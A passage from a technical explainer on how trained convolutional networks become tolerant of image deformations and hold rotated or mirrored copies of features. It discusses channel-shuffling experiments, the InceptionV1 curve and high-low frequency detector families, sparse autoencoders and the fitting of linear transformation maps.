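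$R$ was less closely linked to the error in other experiments. Their correlation was 0.94 for pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), but 0.75 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 0.74 for a reduced version of ImageNet. On SVHN, another collection of digits, $D$ correlated slightly more strongly with the error than $R$ did, at 0.87 against 0.81. In a small network without convolutions, $R$ rose during training instead of falling.

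A correlation across architectures doesn't show that a low $R$ causes a low error. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, suggests that a low $R$ is a sign of a good internal representation more generally. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, support this with artificial data in which each class consists of parts, each part consists of smaller parts, and blank spaces let the parts move a little. Every part also comes in several interchangeable versions. Their networks needed the same number of training examples to stop reacting to small movements as to learn to treat the interchangeable versions alike, and the test error fell at that number too. On this account, a network tolerates deformations because it has learned to recognize the parts.

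### The shuffle and harmless relabelling

Channel shuffling takes a trained network and does the following:

1. List all the filters of a convolutional layer.
2. Put the list in random order and deal the filters out again to the pairs of input and output channels. The nine weights inside each filter stay as they are.
3. Do the same in the other convolutional layers.
4. Run the original, deformed and noisy images through the rewired network, compute $R$ at every layer, and compare it with $R$ at the same layer of the intact network.

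(Tomasini and colleagues describe the operation in a sentence, as "randomly permuting the values of $c, c'$" in the layer formula. This would also fit a milder version that reorders a layer's inputs and its outputs separately. The filters that feed one output channel would then stay together but read the wrong inputs.)

Relabelling, by contrast, reorders the next layer's inputs to match, so the network computes the same function. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) uses this as a security measure, randomising the order of a network's channels to make it harder for an attacker to corrupt chosen weights. The function is preserved only if the orders match everywhere. In a depthwise convolution, for example, each output channel reads a single input channel, so the inputs and outputs must undergo the same permutation.

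Shuffling breaks this match. If we independently reorder the 64 outputs of one layer and the 64 inputs of the next, the chance that the two orders match is about 1 in $10^{89}$.

To see what this does to invariance, take four channels that form two mirrored pairs, $a_1$ with $a_2$ and $b_1$ with $b_2$. For some image, their totals over all positions are 5, 1, 4 and 3. Mirroring the image swaps the members of each pair, which gives 1, 5, 3 and 4. A unit in the next layer reads $a_1$ and $a_2$ with a weight of 1 each and ignores the other two, so it outputs 6 both times. Now suppose that the shuffle does nothing worse than give the unit its own four weights back in random order. There are six ways to place the two ones:

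| Channels the unit reads | Output, original image | Output, mirrored image |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ | 6 | 6 |
| $b_1$ and $b_2$ | 7 | 7 |
| $a_1$ and $b_1$ | 9 | 4 |
| $a_1$ and $b_2$ | 8 | 5 |
| $a_2$ and $b_1$ | 5 | 8 |
| $a_2$ and $b_2$ | 4 | 9 |

Only two of the six placements still put both weights on one pair, which keeps the output invariant. With 64 channels in 32 pairs, the chance falls to 1 in 63, because once the first weight lands on a channel, only one of the 63 remaining channels is that channel's partner. For a unit that reads two complete pairs with four equal weights, the chance is 1 in 1,281. A real unit reads all 64 channels with many different weights, so the chance that a shuffle preserves its invariance is practically zero.

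In deeper layers, shuffling also destroys the copies themselves, because a mirrored copy there has to read the partners of the original's inputs.

Other researchers use the same name for different operations. Sathish and Sheet (2019), in *Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy*, shuffle one channel's *activations* across images without changing the connections, so the next layer receives, for example, channel 3 from the wrong image. If the next layer's output hardly changes, they call the channel redundant. Such swaps harmed LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits, more than they harmed a version with ten times as many weights per layer. This test measures whether a network needs a channel, not whether two channels are transformed copies. *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (2020) reorders the channels again at every step of training and testing,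 so the network can never learn to rely on their order. Tomasini and colleagues shuffle weights, and only after training.

### What happened to the curves

The test plots $R$ against depth for the intact and shuffled networks. If a network relied on spatial pooling alone, the two curves would coincide, because shuffling doesn't change the filters themselves, and a filter that averages neighbouring pixels does so whichever channel it reads. If it relied only on interactions between channels, the shuffled curve would be flat, because nothing in the shuffled network would lower $R$ from one layer to the next.

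Tomasini and colleagues found that in VGG networks trained on CIFAR10 and on ImageNet, $R$ still fell with depth after shuffling, but less than in the intact networks. They report the same comparison for LeNet and for AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They trained each CIFAR10 network at least five times from different random starts, and took pretrained ImageNet networks from a public library. They conclude that both kinds of pooling contribute, but do not estimate the share of each.

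$R$ still falls with depth after the connections are shuffled, which is good evidence for spatial pooling. The pooling layers built into VGG networks don't explain the decrease by themselves, because the untrained networks that Petrini and colleagues examined also had these layers, and their $R$ was about 1 at every depth. Training must therefore change the individual filters in a way that lowers $R$ even when the connections between channels are shuffled.

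### The filters become smooth

Since a filter with equal weights performs spatial pooling, Tomasini and colleagues checked how close the trained filters come to that. They split each filter into nine fixed patterns, ordered from a constant pattern to a rapidly alternating one, and measured how much of the filter each pattern accounts for. (The patterns are the eigenvectors of the discrete Laplace operator on the 3×3 grid.) For layer $k$ and pattern $\Psi_l$, they average over all pairs of channels:

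$$\gamma_{k,l}=\frac{1}{H_{k-1}H_k}\sum_{c,c'}\big[\Psi_l\cdot w^k_{c,c'}\big]^2.$$

A row of three pixels has three patterns, proportional to (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), each scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. The filter (1, 2, 1) has squared projections of 5.33, 0 and 0.67 onto these patterns, so the constant pattern accounts for 89 percent of it. The constant pattern accounts for none of (1, −2, 1), which responds to fine detail. The lopsided filter (1, 2, 0) and its mirror image (0, 2, 1) both give 3, 0.5 and 1.5, so frequency analysis doesn't distinguish a filter from its mirror image. Shuffling doesn't affect the result either, since reassigning the filters to different connections doesn't change their average. Frequency analysis is a useful check on the shuffle because it measures only what individual filters do.

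In VGG11 trained on CIFAR10, the slowly varying patterns came to dominate layers 2 to 6 but not layers 1, 7 and 8, where larger gaps opened between the intact and shuffled curves. On ImageNet, every layer except the first became smooth. On CIFAR10, VGG11 ended up with the same mix of frequencies with or without batch normalisation, and the shuffled curves of the two networks also coincided. These results fit the idea that the shuffled curve reflects the smoothness of the filters.

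In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) had reached a similar result with a simpler measure. They add up the absolute differences between neighbouring weights and divide by the sum of the absolute weights. A constant filter scores 0, and a layer of random 3×3 filters scores about 1.87. Training lowered the score on both CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Filters became smoother in deeper layers on ImageNet but less smooth on CIFAR10, much as in the VGG11 that Tomasini and colleagues studied.

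Ruderman and colleagues also tested the effect directly by blurring the random filters of untrained networks. More blurring made the networks less sensitive to deformation, so smooth filters are enough to produce some tolerance of deformation even when the connections between channels are random, as they are after a shuffle. In another experiment, each class consisted of deformed versions of a single handwritten digit, and networks that had to tolerate stronger deformations learned smoother filters.

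Layers 7 and 8 of VGG11 may differ on CIFAR10 because their inputs are so small. Four pooling layers have already reduced the 32×32 image to 2×2 positions. A 3×3 filter centered on any of these positions covers all four, and the rest of the filter covers only padding, so hardly any spatial detail remains to average over. On ImageNet, the same two layers work on 14×14 positions, and their filters do become smooth. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) treats only the first six layers of VGG11 as relevant for 32×32 images. The large gaps at the end of the CIFAR10 network may therefore reflect image size more than any general tendency of late layers to combine channels.

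### A task that needs no channel pooling

A useful control is a problem that a network can solve by spatial pooling alone. Tomasini and colleagues made images with two bright pixels on an empty background and trained networks to tell whether the pixels were more or less than a fixed distance apart. A small deformation moves each bright pixel by at most one position, which never changes the right answer because no image has a distance close to the threshold.

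In AlexNet and VGG networks trained on this task, $R$ fell with depth as it does for photographs, but shuffling left the curves almost unchanged. Most of the decrease took place in layers 1 to 7, whose filters had become nearly constant. In a smaller network for one-row images, with 12 layers of 1,000 channels each, training changed the first layer's average filter from (0.013, 0.002, −0.007) to (0.29, 0.26, 0.29). When Tomasini and colleagues replaced every filter in this network with its layer's average, the sensitivities stayed the same through most of the network.

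The task is simple enough that we can calculate how the sensitivities should change with depth. Each constant filter spreads a bright pixel over its neighbours. After $k$ layers, the pixel has spread into a bell curve with a width of about $\sqrt k$, just as a random walker ends up about $\sqrt k$ steps from the start after $k$ steps.

- The squared size of a bell curve of width $\sqrt k$ shrinks as $k^{-1/2}$.
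- Moving the curve by one pixel changes it by roughly its slope, and the squared size of the slope shrinks as $k^{-3/2}$. Dividing the two gives $D\sim k^{-1}$.
- Noise is positive at some pixels and negative at others, so one would expect averaging to cancel it. But the first ReLU removes most of the negative values, and the positive ones that remain pile up instead of cancelling. Their squared size stays constant with depth while that of the signal shrinks, so $G\sim k^{1/2}$.

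Together these give $R\sim k^{-3/2}$. Measurements on the small network agreed with the predictions for $D$ and $G$. The calculation also suggests that the same averaging makes trained networks both less sensitive to deformations and more sensitive to noise.

As a control, the task shows that shuffling does not raise $R$ by itself. This control is weak, though. Tomasini and colleagues infer from the unchanged curves that all the channels in a layer are nearly identical, and exchanging nearly identical channels should change little. A harder control would use a network whose channels differ but do no channel pooling. One could also shuffle a GCNN, which has exact transformed copies of each filter. Tomasini and colleagues report neither experiment.

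### Why a gap does not prove that a permutation exists

Shuffling destroys every combination of channels the network has learned, whether or not the channels are transformed copies of each other. Suppose a unit detects dog heads by combining channels for eyes, snouts and ears, none of which is a rotated or mirrored version of another. After a shuffle, the unit might combine channels for wheels, snouts and sky, and its response to deformations will probably change. So a gap between the curves is evidence that combining channels helps, but it does not show that transforming the image permutes the channels, or identify the permutation.

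Shuffling the first layer's filters produces one of the larger gaps on CIFAR10, even though that layer has no transformed copies to combine. It reads the red, green and blue channels of the image, which a deformation moves in the same way, and none is a transformed copy of another. The shuffle must therefore break something other than the pooling of transformed copies, perhaps the match between the filters that one output channel applies to the three colours.

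Another well-developed account of channel structure doesn't rely on matched copies. Guth and Ménard found that the filters of VGG networks use roughly the same few spatial patterns in every layer from the second on, across CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet, and even after training on random labels. When they fixed these patterns in advance and trained only the weights between channels, the network kept most of its accuracy. So most of what a network learns is in the connections between channels, which the shuffle scrambles.

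Guth and Ménard describe these connections using the covariance of the weights, which records the combinations of input channels to which a layer gives large weights. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) models the weights of each unit as a random draw from a distribution with a learned covariance. In this model, the covariances determine what the network computes, and the individual units are interchangeable samples, so no unit needs an exact partner. Shuffling would also destroy the covariances, so it could produce a gap even in a network with no matched pairs of channels.

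A gap in $R = D/G$ can also come from a change in either $D$ or $G$. If $D$ stays at 0.02 after a shuffle while $G$ drops from 0.4 to 0.1, then $R$ rises from 0.05 to 0.2, although the network is no more sensitive to deformations than before. For networks trained on photographs, Tomasini and colleagues show the effect of shuffling only on $R$, so we can't tell whether $D$ or $G$ changed. They show $D$ and $G$ separately for the two-pixel task, where neither changed much.

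The deformations are also small. If a typical neighbourhood turns by only four degrees, the test has little bearing on pairs like the left-facing and right-facing dog heads, because no small smooth deformation turns one into the other. Tomasini and colleagues trained their CIFAR10 networks on both ordinary and mirrored images, which encourages mirrored copies. But $R$ measures the response to gentle bending, and it could be the same whether a network held perfect mirrored pairs or none. Only copies that differ by a slight rotation or stretch could matter here.

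The test can also miss channel pooling, so coinciding curves don't rule it out. In the example with four channels, a unit that gives all of them the same weight outputs 13 for both the original image and the mirrored one. Shuffling four equal weights changes nothing, so the unit remains invariant, even though its invariance depends entirely on adding up channels.

A more selective shuffle would answer some of these objections. If one moved each matched pair of channels as a block, a unit that read $a_1$ and $a_2$ might end up reading $b_1$ and $b_2$, and its output would still be invariant to flips. Combinations such as eye, snout and ear would break as before. Comparing this with the ordinary shuffle would isolate the contribution of the pairs. But it requires knowing which channels form pairs, and the random shuffle cannot reveal that. (Methods that can are the subject of "How is the effect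 of an image transformation on the channels measured?")

No published work seems to have repeated the shuffle on newer networks. Petrini's 2023 thesis reprints the original experiment and says that deep convolutional networks often become tolerant of deformations by learning smooth filters. Studies of more recent designs have mostly measured invariance from the networks' outputs. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), for instance, measured the accuracy of ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, a network that relates image patches to one another without convolutions, on shifted and rescaled ImageNet photographs. With ordinary supervised training, ConvNeXt handled every change better. These accuracy measurements can't establish whether smooth filters or combinations of channels are responsible.

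## Which transformed copies of features have been found in trained networks?

Most of the evidence about particular copies comes from InceptionV1, which a group at OpenAI examined almost channel by channel in a series of articles in 2020 and 2021. One of these, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), sorts the 1,056 channels of the first five layers into families, each containing variations on one feature. To work out what a channel detects, the group collected photographs that activate it, generated images that activate it as strongly as possible, and examined the weights connecting it to neighbouring layers. Some families contain about a dozen versions of a feature at different angles or in different colours.

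### The families

Olah and colleagues describe families related by several kinds of transformation:

| Family | What one member detects | How the members differ |
|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | An arc with a radius of around 60 pixels | Rotation; ten channels around the full circle |
| High-low frequency detectors | Fine texture on one side, coarse or blurred texture on the other | Rotation; fifteen channels around the full circle |
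| Line and edge detectors | A line or edge at one angle | Rotation, repeating after a half turn |
| Hatch detectors | A hatched texture | Rotation, repeating after a quarter turn |
| Colour centre-surround detectors | One hue in the middle, the opposite hue around it | Hue |
| Colour contrast detectors | One hue on one side, the opposite hue on the other | Hue and rotation |
| Circle detectors | A circle of one size | Size |
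| Dog snouts, S-curves, a human beside an animal | The pattern in one left-right arrangement | Horizontal flip |

A line rotated by 180 degrees is the same line, so rotating the image by 180 degrees maps each line detector to itself. The same rotation swaps each curve detector with the detector for the opposite curve, if the network has one.

In colour contrast detectors, moving every colour halfway round the colour wheel has the same effect as turning the picture by 180 degrees. For a channel that responds to red on the left and cyan on the right, either change gives cyan on the left and red on the right. Eight hues and eight angles therefore make 64 combinations but only 32 different detectors.

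Circle detectors fit the idea of a permutation less well. Detectors for small circles are usually in early layers and those for large circles in later layers, so enlarging a photograph moves the response from one layer to another. Reordering the channels within a single layer cannot describe this change.

The first layer also contains copies with light and dark reversed. Its Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or a few stripes at one angle, almost always come in pairs whose weights are each other's negatives. After ReLU, each filter misses edges that its partner detects. Channels in the next layer take input from both filters in a pair and respond to an edge whichever side is darker.

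### Rotating the stimulus

Two channels may look like rotated copies in artificial images and still behave differently on photographs. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, therefore tested the ten curve channels directly:

1. Take photographs that strongly activate one of the channels.
2. Rotate them in small steps.
3. At each angle, record the responses of all ten channels.

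Each channel's response formed a bell-shaped bump around one angle. As one channel's response faded, that of the next one rose.

This is the behaviour that a permutation requires, provided that the angles are evenly spaced. Suppose member $i$ of the family prefers the angle $\theta_i$, and all members share one response curve $h$, so that member $i$ responds to an arc at angle $\varphi$ with $h(\varphi-\theta_i)$. Turning the picture by $\alpha$ changes this to

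$$h(\varphi+\alpha-\theta_i)=h\big(\varphi-(\theta_i-\alpha)\big),$$

which is what a member with preferred angle $\theta_i-\alpha$ gave before the turn. With ten evenly spaced members, a turn of 36 degrees would hand every response to the next member. With uneven spacing there is generally no such turn, even if the members are perfect copies of each other. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are unevenly spaced, so they form a family of copies without forming an exact permutation.

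Cammarata and colleagues also drew artificial curves, which let them vary the angle and the radius separately. The best drawings activated the channels up to 24 standard deviations more strongly than the average photograph did. The responses hardly depended on colour or brightness. But barely visible changes in angle or radius sometimes shifted a response by several standard deviations, so a single smooth curve $h$ is an idealisation.

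The check also doesn't tell us whether the weak responses of different family members match, because it rotates only the images that most strongly activate a channel. Such images are rare. The curve channel that Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely responds at about 11 percent of image positions, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the channel's responses, and strong responses almost always came from curves. Weighted by response strength, clear and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the channel's activity. Some of the remainder came from faint curves that the labelling had missed.

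In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on channels that respond where a fine pattern meets a coarse one, such as where a sharply focused hummingbird meets a blurred background. The test images placed two such patterns side by side and varied the angle of the boundary and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each of the fifteen channels preferred a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full circle.

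### How the weights make copies and combine them

If the copies are genuine, the weights that produce them should also be transformed copies. Write $rc$ for the channel that detects the same feature as channel $c$ after a rotation $r$, with $rc=c$ if the feature has no orientation. The kernel constraint, which earlier described flips, then becomes

$$w_{rc,\,rc'}=r(w_{c,c'}).$$

Olah and colleagues found three kinds of circuits whose weights roughly follow this rule. The rotation changes the output channel in the first kind, the input channel in the second, and both in the third.

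High-low frequency detectors are equivariant to rotation, but their inputs are nearly invariant to it. Schubert and colleagues factorised the weights and found that all the detectors take input from the same two groups of channels in the previous layer. One group responds to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, whatever the angle. In each detector's filters, the fine-texture group has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, and the coarse-texture group has nearly the reverse. This pattern is rotated from one detector to the next.

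The detector that Schubert and colleagues examined seems to get little of its orientation from inputs that are already oriented. One input channel does respond to a contrast between two textures, but its weights in this detector matched those of the ordinary fine-texture channels.

In an **equivariant-to-invariant** circuit, rotation changes the inputs but not the output. To detect a green spot on a purple background, a channel can combine colour contrast detectors around the edge of the spot. At the right-hand edge, green lies to the left and purple to the right; at the top edge, green lies below and purple above. The filter's positive weights must therefore be in a different position around the centre for each orientation of the input detector. Olah and colleagues found this arrangement in the weights, and note that it is the high-low frequency pattern with inputs and outputs exchanged.

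The dog-head circuit does the same for a flip, but over several layers. Olah and colleagues followed the left-facing and right-facing detectors through three layers, where they form two mirrored pathways. At each step, channels in one pathway have negative weights to those in the other, which sharpens the difference between them. For instance, a head-and-neck channel responds to the head only on the correct side of the neck. In the final channel, the positive weights for the two pathways extend from the centre in opposite directions, so the snout ends up at the same point either way. Training could instead have produced a channel that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Some connections from these parts do reach the final channel more directly, bypassing the two pathways.

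Other channels combine only some of the copies. Schubert and colleagues describe a detector for vertical boundaries between objects that has strong positive weights from high-low frequency detectors with fine texture on the left and from those with fine texture on the right. Which object is in focus makes little difference to this channel's response, but the channel still distinguishes vertical boundaries from horizontal ones. In terms of the group, it pools over half turns but not quarter turns.

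**Equivariant to equivariant.** When both layers hold rotated copies, a single angle no longer determines the weights. Olah and colleagues selected four curve detectors at 90-degree intervals in one layer and four in the next, connected by sixteen filters. A later detector has positive weights from the earlier detector at the same angle and negative weights from the one at the opposite angle. Both sets of weights lie along the arc of the curve and rotate with it.

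The filter thus depends on the difference between the two angles, apart from an overall turn. If the earlier detector $c'$ has angle $\theta'$ and the later detector $c$ has angle $\theta$, then

$$w_{c,c'}=r_{\theta'}\big(K_{\theta-\theta'}\big),$$

where $r_{\theta'}$ turns a filter by $\theta'$. Four templates $K_0$, $K_{90}$, $K_{180}$ and $K_{270}$ determine all sixteen filters. A group convolution imposes the same pattern by tying the weights. Olah and colleagues write the rule as $W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$, where $a$ and $b$ are units at particular positions and $T$ transforms both. If $T$ is a shift, this is the weight sharing of any convolutional layer.

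Hue gives a simpler example, because changing the colours moves nothing in the picture. A centre-surround detector has a positive weight from the earlier detector with the same hue, negative weights from those with slightly different hues, and weights near zero from those with very different hues. With four evenly spaced hues and made-up values, the weights would look like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&0&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5&0\\0&-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&0&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

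Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Shifting every hue label by one step in both layers leaves the matrix unchanged.

One circuit can also treat two transformations differently. A line detector has positive weights from colour contrasts across the line and negative weights from contrasts along it, for every pair of hues. Rotating the image makes a different line detector respond, but the same detector responds when the hues change.

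Reading weights in this way is approximate. Many of these connections run through a narrow intermediate layer, and Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU between them. Rebuilding the circuit is a more demanding test. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand, and the artificial detectors' responses approximated those of the learned ones over a range of angles and radii. This is good evidence that the account of the curve detectors is right in outline, but it doesn't extend to families that nobody has rebuilt.

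### A network with sixteen forced rotations

Olah and colleagues then trained a network on ImageNet to see what it would learn if rotated copies were compulsory. The network was loosely based on InceptionV1, with weights tied so that half of its channels came in sixteen rotated copies and the other half were invariant to rotation. They made no effort to tune it and called its accuracy "abysmal".

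It nevertheless learned counterparts of several large families in InceptionV1: curve detectors, boundary detectors, detectors for fur parting in one direction, and detectors for "divots" (sharp curves that stick out). Olah and colleagues regard this as a successful prediction of their earlier work, which had identified these as the features that InceptionV1 repeats at many angles.

The design guarantees sixteen copies of anything the equivariant half learns, so the evidence lies in which features it learned. A feature useful only in upright pictures would have wasted fifteen of its sixteen copies, so the appearance of curves and boundaries suggests that they are useful at every angle. But Olah and colleagues matched the features by eye and did not score how closely they agreed. The network was also untuned and had poor accuracy, so it is weak evidence of whether a good classifier would divide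 its channels in the same way.

### Selected examples, gaps and missing groups

The circuits above are the clearest cases. Olah and colleagues chose the four curve detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, and the hue detectors for their simple connections. Other colour channels respond to a range of colours, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. The wider grouping of features into families is even less certain. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* describes the families as "ad-hoc, human defined collections" and some of them as mere conveniences. Researchers spent months studying a few channels but only a few minutes on many others.

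The claim that most early-layer features are equivariant to rotation, hue or scale is based on this classification. The claim is plausible for the large families, which anyone can inspect, but it is an expert's overall impression and has no error rate.

Even the ten curve detectors, the best-studied family, leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations they cover. "Double curve" channels, which respond to curves at two quite different angles, partly explain the gaps because they help fill them. These channels don't belong to a clean cycle of ten, and a rotation that moves one of their two preferred curves onto another detector's curve may leave the second curve without a match.

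Some other variants belong to no obvious group of image transformations. InceptionV1 has dog-head channels for short and long snouts, and versions of one feature for humans and for dogs. Another network, trained to recognise places, has versions of features for different camera perspectives. No fixed pixel operation like mirroring turns every photograph of a dog into one of a human, and lengthening a snout twice may make it longer than any channel detects. Olah and colleagues consider these variants "essentially the same thing" as equivariance. The variants may well arise in a similar way, but the equation $f_k(\tau x)=P\,\tau f_k(x)$ has no meaning for them until someone defines $\tau$.

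Outside InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but called this evidence anecdotal. Schubert and colleagues showed that the high-low frequency detectors in three other networks also combine a fine-texture and a coarse-texture component. In an AlexNet trained on places, they found only candidates for three directions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reported curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, each responding consistently to one angle, so this family, at least, does not depend on convolution.

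### Automating the search

Finding these families by hand took years and missed features that no single channel represents. Some channels in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated things, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has channels by spreading each feature over several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to undo this. It learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, where each direction is a fixed combination of channels.

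In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same five early layers. Their dictionaries contained directions that matched the known curve detectors and others that filled several of the gaps between them. One double curve channel split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a remaining double curve feature. When Gorton increased the penalty that keeps the number of active features small, the double feature shrank and the two ordinary ones grew. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples without a systematic count. If the examples are typical, the curve family is more complete than the ten channels alone, and a rotation permutes directions more neatly than it permutes channels.

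A second method is designed to find copies. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, recorded the activations of one InceptionV1 layer for 32 versions of each image, at sixteen rotations with and without a flip. A crosscoder receives only the activations for the original image and predicts those for all 32 versions. Each feature it learns therefore has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version. Rotating a feature means shifting these blocks around a circle, and two features are copies if a shift, possibly with a flip, makes their blocks match.

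Grouping the features by their best match produced clusters that largely correspond to the hand-made families. Comparing the blocks within a feature also shows that feature's own symmetry, since a curve feature matches itself only after a full turn, while a line feature does so after half a turn. The method groups rotated copies together by design, because it takes the best match over all 32 versions. The more interesting results are the separation between families and the difference between curves and lines, which do not follow from the design. However, Gorton judged the correspondence between clusters and families from a two-dimensional map of the clusters, and the paper covers only one layer of one network.

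Later work has done more to extend the tools than to extend the survey. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests a sparse autoencoder adapted to symmetric data. On artificial data in which features had 8, 16 or 32 transformed copies, the adapted autoencoder recovered the features better than ordinary sparse autoencoders but reconstructed the data less accurately. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists an automated account of the whole network as future work.

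Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, question whether separate copies are the right description. Their method groups the directions of a dictionary into blocks, so that one feature can occupy several dimensions. On InceptionV1, a single block responded to curves at every angle, and its activity moved along a closed loop as the curve rotated. They argue that the network has one continuous curve feature, which the sparse autoencoder had split into many.

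They split the loop into harmonics, which repeat once, twice, three times and so on during a full turn. The first three account for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variation. Turning the curve by an angle $\alpha$ advances harmonic $\omega$ by $\omega\alpha$, so in these coordinates the effect is a rotation for any angle. This is compatible with describing the effect as a permutation of channels, because ten evenly spaced detectors would sample the loop at ten points, and a turn of 36 degrees would move each point to the next. The individual channels also remain real parts of the network, because ReLU acts on each of them separately.

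In the 2020 article by Olah and colleagues, line and edge detectors repeat after a half turn, but curve detectors repeat only after a full turn, as they do in Gorton's crosscoder. Fel and colleagues, however, credit Olah and colleagues with observing that some families of curve detectors repeat after a half turn, and suggest that the second harmonic explains this because it also repeats after a half turn.

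## How is the effect of an image transformation on the channels measured?

In the equation $f_k(\tau x)=P\,\tau f_k(x)$, only $P$ is unknown. We can record every channel of a trained network for an image and its mirror image, but the network doesn't specify $P$, and possibly no permutation fits. We call the change that a transformation makes to a layer's channels the hidden map. Some methods fit this map from examples, and others look for a counterpart to each channel. A third group assumes a particular map in advance or uses a test that works without knowing it.

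### Fitting a linear map

Lenc and Vedaldi fit the map. Write $\phi(x)$ for all the numbers that a layer produces from an image, as one list of length $d$. For a transformation $g$, they look for a matrix $A_g$ and an offset $b_g$ such that

$$\phi(gx)\approx A_g\,\phi(x)+b_g,$$

with the same $A_g$ and $b_g$ for every image. A permutation is the special case in which $b_g$ is zero and each row and column of $A_g$ contains a single 1. The fit minimises

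$$\lambda\,\mathcal R(A_g)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(\phi(gx_i),\,A_g\phi(x_i)+b_g\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the mismatch on each of $n$ training images, $\mathcal R$ is a penalty on the matrix, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The penalty matters because $A_g$ is so large. Even for a small array of HOG cells, the matrix had about a million entries, and Lenc and Vedaldi fitted it to 1,000 images. Without a penalty, the fit reproduced the training images but failed on new ones. Penalising the sum of the squared entries helped. The best results came from also limiting the number of non-zero entries in each row to $k$:

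$$\mathcal R_k(A)=\begin{cases}\text{sum of the squared entries of }A & \text{if every row has at most } k \text{ non-zero entries,}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $k=1$, each feature of the transformed image would depend on a single feature of the original, as in a permutation. For HOG, $k=5$ worked best, which leaves about 0.2 percent of the entries non-zero. For a half turn, which permutes HOG features exactly, the sparse fit predicted the features without error. The two other fits used the same images but did not recover the permutation. So a dense fitted matrix is weak evidence that no permutation exists.

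Lenc and Vedaldi also restricted each row to an $m\times m$ neighbourhood around the place the feature came from. On a 9×9 array of cells with $k=5$ and $m=3$, this cut the fitting time from 281 seconds to 13.

For convolutional networks they built the restriction into an extra layer, the transformation layer, which works in two steps:

1. Move each value to its transformed position, within the same channel.
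2. Apply a bank of $m\times m$ filters that can mix all the channels at nearby positions, with one set of filters per output channel.

The filters are the same at every position because a flip or rotation acts in the same way across the whole image. In the notation for flips, the first step is $\tau$, and the second would be exactly $P$ if each output channel had a single non-zero weight, equal to 1, in the middle of one filter. For the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, which has 256 channels of 13×13 positions, an unrestricted matrix would have about 1.9 billion entries, while a transformation layer with $m=3$ has about 590,000.

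For upside-down flips in AlexNet's early layers, where sparse fitting worked well, the best sparse maps had $k=25$ entries per row, five times as many as those for HOG. This suggests that the hidden map is further from a permutation in a learned network than in hand-designed features. But some of the extra entries may only correct for the effect of the stride, and a regression can also spread its weight over several channels that respond alike. Lenc and Vedaldi report how well their maps work, but not how close the matrices are to permutations.

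They fitted the maps to values from before the ReLU, because fitting after it was harder. The choice would make no difference for a permutation, since ReLU acts on each number separately, but it does for other linear maps. For example, a map that subtracts the second channel from the first turns −1 and −3 into 2, but if ReLU is applied first, both inputs become 0 and so does the result. A map that fits well before the ReLU can therefore fail after it.

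### Judging the map by the classifier

A map can predict features accurately on average and still miss the details that later layers use. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore tried a second loss, based on the network's task. Split the network into its first layers $\phi_1$ and the remaining layers $\phi_2$. Transform the image by $g^{-1}$, run it through $\phi_1$, apply the map to undo the transformation, and let $\phi_2$ classify the result:

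$$\ell\big(y_i,\;\phi_2(A_g\,\phi_1(g^{-1}x_i)+b_g)\big).$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label, and training adjusts only $A_g$ and $b_g$. The original AlexNet ranked a wrong class first for 43% of untransformed ImageNet images.

| Where the correction is applied | Left-right flip | Upside-down flip | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Layer 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
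| Layer 2 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Layer 3 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Layer 4 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Layer 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

For quarter turns, a linear correction recovers almost all of the lost accuracy when applied in the first layer and about two thirds when applied in the fifth. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that deeper layers hold more specialised information, which may be impossible to transform perfectly if the transformation was not part of training.

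The correction has many weights and learns from labelled images, so it might improve the classifier in ways unrelated to rotation. Any such effect is probably not large, because in the left-right column the same extra layer, with just as many weights, never brought the error below 0.43.

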